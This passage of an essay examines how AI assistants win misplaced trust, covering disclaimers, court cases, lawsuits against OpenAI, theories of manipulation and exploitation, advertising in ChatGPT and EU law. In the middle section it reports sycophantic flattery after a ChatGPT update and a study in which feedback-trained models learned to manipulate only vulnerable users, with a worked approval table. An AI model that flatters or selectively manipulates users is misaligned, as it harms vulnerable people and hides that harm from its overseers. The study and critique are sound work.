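A human-like manner probably misleads people more about an assistant's aims than about its competence. In the drone experiment, a human-like robot was hardly more persuasive than a text box. But a user who hears that the assistant is "so glad" she asked may conclude that it cares about her. She may then stop wondering whether the firm gains from the assistant's recommendations. The holiday-booking example illustrated this kind of misplaced trust.

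Users often know that they are talking to a machine. Simone Natale's book *Deceitful Media* (2021) uses the term "banal deception" for everyday illusions that users help to create because they find them useful or pleasant. Someone who thanks a voice assistant plays along because talking to it feels more natural that way, not because she thinks it has feelings. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT, was shocked by how readily people treated it as a person, even though it did little more than rephrase what they typed.

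A firm can fairly say that it hasn't deceived users about an illusion they knowingly join, much as an actor doesn't deceive an audience, but this defence doesn't cover beliefs that users never agreed to pretend about. A woman may enjoy treating her assistant as a friend and still want to know how often its medical advice is wrong. If its friendly manner leads her to overestimate the advice, her willingness to play along doesn't excuse the firm. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI did not significantly change how much it swayed them, so knowing that the speaker is an AI may offer little protection.

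### Whether a disclaimer cancels the impression

ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A firm might argue that users who have seen such a notice cannot complain of deception.

The worked example shows the flaw in this defence. A user who thinks the tax assistant is right 95% of the time already expects one wrong answer in twenty, so she learns nothing new from a notice that it "can make mistakes". She would start checking only if the notice brought her estimate below 92.5%. A notice that the assistant gets about one question in seven wrong would do that, but "can make mistakes" is equally true of an assistant that fails once in seven answers and one that fails once in a million.

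The advice to check is better, because following it would raise her average gain from 2.5 to 5.5 per question. But she mistakenly estimates that checking isn't worth the trouble. And if the firm charges 6 per question, a customer who obeyed the notice and checked everything would lose 0.5 on each question.

Firms have a reasonable case for short, general notices, because an assistant that handles thousands of different tasks has no single error rate and people stop reading long warnings. A general notice may also be enough for users who don't overestimate the product. The case is much weaker when a firm's own advertisements show people relying on the product without checking anything.

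Two cases show how much depends on the circumstances. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But its answer linked to another page of the website, which explained that the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

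Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, because a customer had no reason to think that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not need to find that Air Canada had intended to mislead anyone, and it made no such finding.

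Warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told the journalist that it couldn't open the link he provided, he knew that it could make things up, and he had a copy of the real lawsuit. He soon established that the story was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not proved fault or damages.

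The cases arose in different countries and under different areas of law, but they are easy to reconcile. The journalist had specific warnings about the answer in front of him and could check it in minutes. Moffatt was asking a company about its own policy and had no such warning. Most users of a general assistant are somewhere between the two, because they have seen a general notice but often lack the documents or knowledge to check a particular answer. *Walters* leaves open what a firm owes to a user who believes a false answer and acts on it, since the journalist did neither.

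### The legal test in the United States

US consumer law applies a different test from Carson's. Under the policy that the FTC adopted in 1983 and restated in 2016, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances (FTC 2016). "Material" means likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product. The law also prohibits "unfair" practices, under a separate test.

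The agency does not have to prove that the firm intended to deceive. A firm can therefore break the law even if it only foresaw that buyers would form a false belief, or failed to foresee it. This makes sense for a regulator, which has to protect buyers and can seldom prove what a company's managers were thinking, but it means that a legal finding of deception doesn't show that the firm deceived people in the moral sense. State laws vary. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, covers the omission of a material fact only if the seller intends others to rely on the omission.

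The FTC judges whether a practice is deceptive by the overall impression it creates. Under its policy, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a practice is aimed at a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A practice aimed at 14-year-olds could therefore be deceptive even if it wouldn't mislead a software engineer.

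False accuracy figures are the simplest case. In 2025 the agency accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed to an order that forbids such claims without evidence. An accuracy figure is plainly material when people buy a product to tell them whether something is true. The test is harder to apply to a warm manner or a confident tone, because a court first has to decide what they communicate.

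### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Several American states are now asking courts to decide such questions. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

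The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as reliable when it isn't. It describes advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and alleges that they never mention ChatGPT can be wrong. It also quotes Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, it cites lawyers fined for filing invented cases, incorrect tax advice, and an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news.

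Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 45% figure comes from several companies' assistants answering only questions about news, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT helps a farmer. A farm may have used ChatGPT successfully, in which case the advertisement would at worst be a half-truth. Florida would have to show that reasonable viewers took it to mean that other people could expect similar results, and that this was false. Altman's line is more specific than ordinary boasting, but OpenAI could argue that nobody took it literally.

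Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and speak like a person so that they would keep talking and buy subscriptions. Its complaint cites a newspaper's finding that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little unless we know how often "yes" was the right answer. A more telling example is Allan Brooks, whose long conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a great mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. If that is accurate, a false belief led directly to a payment, though this would not by itself show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

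*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. On September 28, Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language. The request to stop misrepresentation follows directly from the law on deception, but the request about first-person language needs evidence that the word "I" misleads reasonable people, and most adults have used machines that say "I" for years without confusion.

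On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. According to the states, the results include dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouragement to self-harm. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

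Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI led people to think ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. This allegation fits the legal test particularly well. OpenAI knows what tests it ran, and customers have no way to find out. The allegation about simulated compassion is closer to Placani's concern, and for that one the states will have to show that the chatbot's manner conveyed something false that mattered to users' decisions.

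OpenAI's public response has mostly been about protecting children. It points to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August, and adds that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also wants industry-wide AI policies. These measures affect how dangerous ChatGPT is now, but not whether earlier claims about it were true.

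Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before August, but the states doubt that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October that some of the new protections for teenagers don't work as intended. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* points out that when the eight suits began, no court had found their allegations to be true.

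### When only unreasonable users are misled

Suppose a firm doesn't lie, publishes its error rates clearly and gives its assistant a sensible tone. Nearly everyone understands what the product can do, but a few people still decide it is infallible and act on all of its answers.

American law once gave such people more protection. A federal appeals court said that the FTC Act was made for the public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Before 1983, a "capacity to deceive" was enough to make an advertisement illegal. The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* describes the change to the present standard, which critics said would make deception harder to prove.

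The change has a good reason behind it, which is that almost any true statement will mislead somebody. In a 1963 case, the FTC remarked that selling Danish pastry baked elsewhere isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. A firm that had to prevent every possible misunderstanding could hardly say anything useful, and the warnings needed for the most credulous customers would make the product worse for everyone else.

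Morally, a firm hasn't deceived users who trust its assistant too much if it neither wants their mistake nor acts to keep it going. But if a firm discovered that its most credulous users spend the most, and adjusted its assistant to encourage whatever they believe, it would be deceiving those users intentionally, even if the changes would never fool a reasonable person. A fraudster who writes to a thousand people, knowing that only the three most gullible will reply, still deceives those three.

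A standard based on the average reasonable consumer seems too lenient for an AI assistant, which could recognise a particular user's mistake and correct it in its next sentence. A television advertiser can't tell which of its millions of viewers have misunderstood, but an assistant talks to one person at a time and may remember earlier conversations. If a user writes that she has stopped seeing her doctor because the assistant is never wrong, her mistake is plain from the message. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were this credulous, that would be 1.2 million people.

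A firm should also be slow to assume that only unreasonable people overtrust its product. The people who overestimated the models in Steyvers and colleagues' study were ordinary adults. It is hard to call a mistake unreasonable if most people make it after reading a product's answers.

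## When winning trust becomes manipulation

A firm can win trust unfairly without causing false beliefs. Suppose a car salesman learns that a customer's father has just died, and mentions that his own father always drove this make of car. The remark may be true, and the customer may draw no false conclusion from it. But it has nothing to do with the car's quality, and the salesman makes it because he expects the customer's grief to help him make the sale. This looks like manipulation, although no definition of deception covers it.

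Philosophers agree much more on whether examples like this are manipulative than on why. The disagreement matters for AI firms because the main accounts of manipulation differ on which ordinary product features are manipulative. Three cases show how the accounts differ.

In the flattery case, a woman asks an assistant about her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. The assistant warmly praises the plan's real strengths and mentions her thin cash reserves only in half a sentence at the end. She comes away too confident in both the plan and the assistant. The developer had trained the model on ratings from users, who like praise.

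In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, describes Alan, who tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his poor mental health. The chatbot replies that it hurts to hear how hard things have been and that it will be there when he needs it, and its avatar smiles. Alan begins to trust it. Trusting a person who responded this way would make sense, because people who show compassion usually feel it and want to help. A stranded driver, for example, has some reason to prefer a stranger who looks concerned to one who offers help in a monotone. If, as Masotti assumes, current AI systems have no emotions, their displays of compassion are not evidence that they are trustworthy, but people respond to them out of habit.

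In the placement case, the holiday-booking assistant recommends a hotel that has paid for the recommendation. Everything it tells the user about the hotel is true, but it doesn't mention the payment.

### Influence that bypasses reason

On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to think. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) describes it as influence that undermines autonomous rational choice. Subliminal advertising, if it worked, would be a clear example, because someone who doesn't know she has seen a message can't consider whether it gives her a reason to buy anything.

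Many manipulators need their victims to think, so defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning leaves out too much. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief so that Othello will infer that his wife is unfaithful. The definition also covers too much, since a nurse's calm voice lowers a patient's fear without giving him any argument, and nobody minds.

The companion case fits best of the three. Masotti cites studies in which people were polite to computers while denying that computers have feelings, so the habit seems to persist even when people reflect on it. The flattery case fits only partly, because the woman does think about the plan's real strengths. The hotel case doesn't fit at all. The guest compares price and location as carefully as she otherwise would, but someone was paid to select the facts she uses. An account that doesn't count undisclosed payment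 as manipulation probably leaves out something important.

### Trickery

The American philosopher Robert Noggle explains Iago's case better in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), starting from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can all go wrong. A belief can be false, a fear out of proportion, and a desire stronger than the reasons for it. Manipulators try to make someone's mental states go wrong in one of these ways, much as liars do with beliefs. Iago wants Othello to feel a jealousy that Iago knows is groundless. The salesman wants grief to count for more in the choice of a car than the salesman himself thinks it should.

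Whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer believes she is leading someone into a mistake. A friend who sincerely but wrongly thinks you ought to be angry with your boss isn't manipulating you when she tries to make you angry.

Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. Suppose a man sulks for days until his partner lends him money. She isn't mistaken about anything, because the sulking is unpleasant and will stop if she lends him the money. Noggle has since argued that such pressure also produces a mistake, because it gets people to give in against their better judgement. That may be true of some people who give in, but others have sensibly decided that ending the sulking is worth the money.

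On Noggle's account, the hotel recommendation is manipulative if the firm knows that users think the assistant chose the hotel for their benefit. The companion's designers manipulate Alan if they design its smile to win trust they think is unfounded, but not if they sincerely think, even wrongly, that the app will support him. Flattering the woman isn't manipulative on this account as long as nobody at the firm meant her to overrate her plan or the assistant.

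### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (2019), which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote with online advertising in mind, defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. One of its examples is a leaked Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, which described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotions. But an advertisement timed for such a moment could manipulate a teenager even if everything in it were true, because she wouldn't know why it had appeared then and couldn't take the timing into account.

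The sulking partner is also a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, since he hides nothing. So is a parent who says "after all I've done for you", because the child knows what the parent is doing and feels guilty anyway.

This account explains very well why undisclosed payment is wrong and why a clear label makes such a difference. It is less convincing about the companion. Alan knows that he is talking to software, but he may not realise that its concern helps to keep him subscribing. If the firm tells him, the influence is no longer hidden, but his trust may not change. Masotti doubts that regular notices telling users their companion feels nothing would do much. When Sherry Turkle and her colleagues showed 30 children how a robot called Cog worked, the children went back to treating it as a playmate within minutes. Masotti acknowledges that adults may be different. But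 if notices don't work on them either, a firm could disclose the influence without reducing the harm.

Flattery from an AI system is hidden in one respect, because the user can't see that training on ratings shaped the answer. It also exploits a common weakness, but the intention to manipulate is missing.

### Careless influence

In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden or intended to mislead. In his view, manipulators want to affect a person and don't care whether their method shows the person any reasons. The sulking partner clearly fits this description, as does a company that fills a social media feed with whatever keeps people scrolling. Some of the posts will be informative and others merely infuriating, and the company would replace one kind with the other if that kept people scrolling longer.

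But a shop owner might truthfully advertise the lowest prices in town only because that advertisement brought in more customers than a jingle did. Klenk's account seems to make this owner a manipulator, although the customers got exactly the information they needed and a good reason to shop there. The owner's attitude may not be admirable, but it is hard to see what the customers could complain about.

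All three AI cases can count as manipulation on this view, but a firm can avoid manipulating users by taking care. A companion app could display concern only when the product will behave as the display suggests. Masotti discusses this idea and points out that the meaning of emotional displays varies between cultures, and that the owner can change the product or shut it down regardless of what the companion has promised. If a firm managed this, the smile would give Alan some reason to rely on the app.

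| Account | Flattery | Companion's displayed feelings | Undisclosed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Partly | Yes | No |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Only if the firm means users to overrate the plan or the assistant | If designers think the trust is unfounded | Yes, if the firm knows what users assume |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Only if intended | If the firm intends it and users don't know its purpose | Yes |
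| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes, unless the firm takes care | Yes, unless the firm takes care | Yes, unless the firm takes care |

Noggle's account seems the best guide to whether a firm has treated a particular user badly, because it identifies the mistake that the user can complain about. Klenk's is more useful for judging how a firm builds its products, because the people building them rarely intend anyone to make a mistake but often choose whatever improves a metric.

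### Manipulation that nobody planned

A model trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter people, just as it can learn to sound too confident, without anyone planning it.

This seems to have happened with the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which it thought had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version.

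In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, only some of whom were open to manipulation. Even when these were just 2% of users, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. This is more worrying than flattery of everyone, which is at least easy to notice.

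A hypothetical example shows why training can have this result. Suppose 70% of all users give honest answers a thumbs up. Among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, 95% give flattery a thumbs up. Other users find flattery annoying, and only 60% of them do.

| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% |
| Flatters everyone | 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.7% |
| Flatters only the vulnerable | 0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.5% |

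Training a model for users' approval favours one that flatters only vulnerable users. The developer would see an improvement of half a percentage point and have no reason to suspect a problem. Real training need not have this result, since developers reward more than approval and real users differ from simulated ones. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested barely changed the share of risky answers.

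The accounts disagree about whether a developer in this position has manipulated anyone. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, the model's flattery could be manipulative even though no person is a manipulator. Noggle requires an intention, as do Susser and his co-authors, so on their accounts the developer has at this stage done nothing worse than make a harmful product. On Klenk's account, the developer may be a manipulator from the start. It wanted people's approval, and if it never checked whether the answers earned that approval by giving people good reasons, it was careless in the way he describes.

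Once the developer learns of the effect and keeps it, its motive matters, as it did for deception. If it keeps the flattery because flattered users stay longer, it is clearly manipulating them on both Noggle's account and Klenk's. If it keeps the flattery only because it has no good fix yet, it isn't manipulating them on either account. A developer that neglects the problem is careless but doesn't intend anyone to make a mistake, so Klenk would call it a manipulator and Noggle would not.

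Outsiders can't know a company's motives, but they can look at what it did when ratings conflicted with other evidence. OpenAI released its update despite the testers' doubts, which looks careless. It then withdrew the update even though users in the trial had liked it. A firm intent on exploiting flattery would have been slow to do that, but public criticism also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act. A developer's motives would be better tested if it found the narrower kind of manipulation, aimed at 2% of users who never complain.

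### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives the maker of an assistant a reason to care about what users buy, as well as whether they come back. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence answers and would appear separately below them, clearly labelled. Advertisers would not see conversations or be able to buy users' data. OpenAI would show no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Users could turn off personalisation, and the more expensive subscriptions would carry no advertisements. The company also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

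When OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, it said it would choose them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Users of the free version could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT avoids the main fault in the hotel case, because the label shows that somebody has paid and the payment doesn't change the answer. Critics doubt the promises will last, or think they don't address the real danger.

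In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that paid influence can be much subtler in a conversation than in search results, because an assistant can respond to a person's particular questions and doubts. They compare using an assistant to talking with a textbook's author instead of reading the book. They cite two reviews of experiments, one covering 121 trials, which found AI about as persuasive as people. This shows that an assistant could sell things effectively, but not that ChatGPT tries to. Persuading people with good arguments also isn't manipulation.

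Schneier and Sanders's comparison with Google is stronger evidence. Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, and they say paid placements in its results are now sometimes indistinguishable from the rest. OpenAI could go the same way through small steps that each look harmless. Schneier and Sanders want governments to require disclosure of paid endorsements, ban advertisements for dangerous products such as cigarettes, and fund publicly run AI models as an alternative.

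In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Jitse Goutbeek (2026), formerly of the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, is more concerned about the assistant than about the advertisements. Goutbeek argues that advertising rewards firms for making users emotionally dependent so that they find it hard to leave, for building agreeable, human-like assistants that keep people talking, and for collecting intimate details that make advertisements more valuable. A firm could do all of this without letting advertisers influence any answers, so a promise of independent answers doesn't meet the objection. OpenAI's statement about time spent does address it, but outsiders would find that promise much harder to check than a label.

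Goutbeek's argument applies to more than advertising, though. A firm that earns its money from subscriptions also gains from dependent users, so advertising adds to an incentive that already exists. Masotti, for example, describes Replika, a popular companion app, as built to maximise subscriptions.

In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) names the general problem, which is that users trust an AI agent that seems supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The harms Erickson lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance. The description fits the hotel case exactly. It fits a labelled advertisement under an honest answer much less well, unless the firm has also made the assistant friendlier to keep people using the product that shows the advertisements.

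OpenAI replies that advertisements pay for free access. Free and cheap versions are expensive to run, and advertising gives people who can't afford a better subscription a more capable assistant than they would otherwise get. This is a good reason to carry advertisements, but it doesn't justify manipulative ones, because labelled advertisements also bring in money. The users who see advertisements are the ones who pay least, so if the advertisements exploited people's weaknesses, they would harm the group the policy was meant to help.

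ChatGPT carried advertisements in 89 countries by October 21, according to OpenAI, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers had grown more than fivefold since late August. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model now infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation to select advertisements.

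The advertisements have also become more conversational. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an advertisement talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Users know who the sponsor is, so the influence isn't hidden as a secret payment is. But businesses can now sell through the kind of dialogue that worried Schneier and Sanders.

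OpenAI's announcement *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company's checks help keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. It also reports good results for WeightWatchers and a wellness brand called Dose. A rule about where advertisements appear doesn't stop a weight-loss company from advertising beside a recipe. If OpenAI chose that advertisement using a person's past chats about her weight, the rule would do little to protect her, so it matters whether the company excludes sensitive chats when matching advertisements to users.

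In March OpenAI reported that advertisements had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It gave no figures, and the result is hard to interpret because trust should stay the same whether the advertisements are harmless or do harm that users don't notice.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans concern manipulation. Both have applied since February 2025, and a firm that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

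The broader ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must also materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

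The other ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has similar conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The harm condition excludes most everyday cases. A traveller who spends €20 more on a hotel because a hidden payment influenced the recommendation has a fair complaint, but she has hardly suffered significant harm. An AI companion that persuades a suicidal user to stop seeing his doctor could well meet the condition. The act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, which might cover years of dependence on a companion, though it would be difficult to prove what caused the harm. The preamble also states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law.

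Article 5 is less demanding about intention, which puts it closer to Klenk's view than to Noggle's. Distorting behaviour can be either the system's objective or its effect. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take the view that the ban can cover manipulative techniques a system picked up in training without anyone intending them, even though the article uses the word "purposefully". A developer that has taken proper precautions is in a better position.

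Goutbeek thinks existing European rules contain many of the right principles but will be very hard to enforce, because the harm happens in private conversations and affects some users much more than others. He proposes restricting advertisements on AI products that people use for emotional support, imposing a duty of care in emotionally sensitive settings, and having independent bodies rate AI companions for safety, as Euro NCAP does for cars.

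He hoped that the Digital Fairness Act would include these measures. The European Commission proposed the act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid traders from designing online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some infringements.

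Article 10 does not require significant harm, so it could cover the overpriced hotel, which Article 5 of the AI Act almost certainly doesn't. It is less clear whether an assistant's warm tone counts as part of an interface's design. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough when they deal with AI agents. They welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, which would help consumer law cover a companion that keeps people talking even if they buy nothing.

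A separate provision, Article 17, deals with features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. According to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an earlier leaked draft covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating a relationship. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. An off switch seems an especially weak safeguard for users of AI companions, because someone who believes the companion cares about him has little reason to look for it.

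The proposal also recognises that circumstances can make a person vulnerable, but only if they are grave enough to impair judgement. Ordinary loneliness might not qualify, although a companion could easily exploit it. The Commission also left out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which its own impact assessment had favoured. Goutbeek's proposed limit on advertising in emotional settings would require an amendment. In mid-November the European Parliament and the member states had yet to take positions on the act, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

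## Profiting from trust the firm did not create, and the duty to correct it

A firm that deceives or manipulates no one can still profit from overtrust it did not cause, just as a seller can profit from a buyer's mistake. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats and thought he was buying them. The court held that the farmer had no legal duty to correct a mistake he had not caused, even if he knew of it. But the chief justice, Alexander Cockburn, said he was not deciding what a scrupulously moral person would do.

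Suppose customers overestimate the tax assistant because of press coverage, and its maker knows this but says nothing. The maker is then in the farmer's position, and the complaint against it must be that it exploits the customers' mistake or fails to warn them.

### Unfair advantage

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers agree that exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, but they disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. A person can be exploited and still benefit. In an example of John Locke's, a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The captain is better off paying than losing his ship, but Locke thought the price unjust because it depended on the captain's distress.

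In *Exploitation* (1996), the American philosopher Alan Wertheimer compared the price with what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. The anchor would cost £100 there, so the captain gains compared with having no anchor but loses £4,900 compared with a fair deal. This test works better than comparing each side's share of the benefit. If the ship is worth £100,000, the captain gains £95,000 from the deal and the seller only £4,900, so by that measure the captain would be exploiting the seller.

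In such a market, nobody in the worked example would pay 6 per question for the tax assistant, because its answers are worth at most 5.5 to someone who knows how accurate it is. On Wertheimer's account, a firm that charges 6 therefore takes unfair advantage of its customers, even though journalists caused the customers' mistake.

At a price of 2, by contrast, the overtrusting user still loses 3 per question because she doesn't check, but neither the firm nor anyone else receives that 3. The firm would earn 2 from her whether or not she knew the facts, so unless a competitive market would have made the assistant cheaper, it gains nothing from her mistake and doesn't exploit it. Leaving her uninformed may still be wrong as a failure to help.

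Wertheimer's account needs a qualification, because sellers may sometimes charge for knowing more than their customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that universities routinely do this. An AI firm could argue that it paid to produce its test results and need not share them. But a student knows that she lacks the knowledge she is paying for, while the tax customer doesn't know that she is missing anything.

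How the buyer came to be in a weak position also matters. Someone who forgot her lunch has no complaint if she has to buy a sandwich, but if her lunch was stolen, a seller who exploits that may be treating her unfairly. Similarly, a customer who ignored a clear accuracy figure on the order page has a weaker complaint than one who trusted the product too much because of a newspaper report.

### Failing to protect people who depend on you

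The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special responsibilities to people whose interests depend heavily on what we do, even if we promised them nothing and did not cause their dependence. For example, if a child is drowning and only one person on the beach can swim, that person has to help, no matter who let the child into the water.

Goodin's 1987 essay on exploitation lists people against whom it is unfair to press an advantage, including those who can't look after their own interests, those who are no match for you, and those who have stopped playing for advantage themselves. A user who trusts her assistant as she would a friend belongs to the last group, which explains why taking advantage of her seems worse than outwitting a wary buyer at a car auction. On Goodin's account, the firm also has some responsibility at a price of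 2, because that responsibility comes from her dependence and not from the firm's profit.

One objection is that people could then create duties for others just by trusting them. A shopkeeper doesn't take on a financial adviser's duties because a customer trusts him. Goodin could reply that a person's vulnerability depends on how much she stands to lose and who else could protect her, not on trust alone. A user who also employs an accountant depends little on a tax assistant, while a user who has no doctor and asks an assistant about chest pains depends on it a great deal. A firm that offers to answer health questions has little ground to object to that dependence.

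### How a beneficial deal can be wrong

If exploitation can benefit its victim, it is hard to see why it should be wrong. Suppose the anchor seller has no duty to sell and may sail away. Selling at £5,000 is better for the captain than leaving, so it is unclear how selling could be wrong if leaving is permissible. Philosophers call this the nonworseness problem.

One response is that such deals often aren't wrong. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the parties validly consent in many standard examples of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of these deals are permissible.

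Others reply that even if you may choose not to act, you may not act in any way you like. Joe Horton, a philosopher in London, gives the example of two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but you would lose your arms either way, so you may refuse. It would still be wrong to save only one, since saving both would require no greater sacrifice. The anchor seller might likewise be free to sail away but obliged to charge a fair price if he sells. This reply seems right to many people, though it awkwardly implies that someone who saves one child acts wrongly while someone who saves neither does not.

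This puzzle helps AI firms less than it seems to. The captain knows what he is buying and would pay £5,000 with full information. A customer whose purchase depends on overtrust would refuse if she knew the facts, usually because the deal is bad for her. In the worked example, no sale that depends on the user's mistake leaves her better off. She benefits only at prices below 2.5, and a well-informed user would pay those prices too, since she can do everything the mistaken user does and also check the answers. A firm that sells only because its customers are mistaken therefore can't usually claim to benefit them. Its customers' consent also counts for less, because the firm knows it rests on a mistake.

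Correcting a customer's overtrust can sometimes leave her worse off. If she hears that an assistant fails one time in seven, she might panic and give up a tool that would still have served her well.

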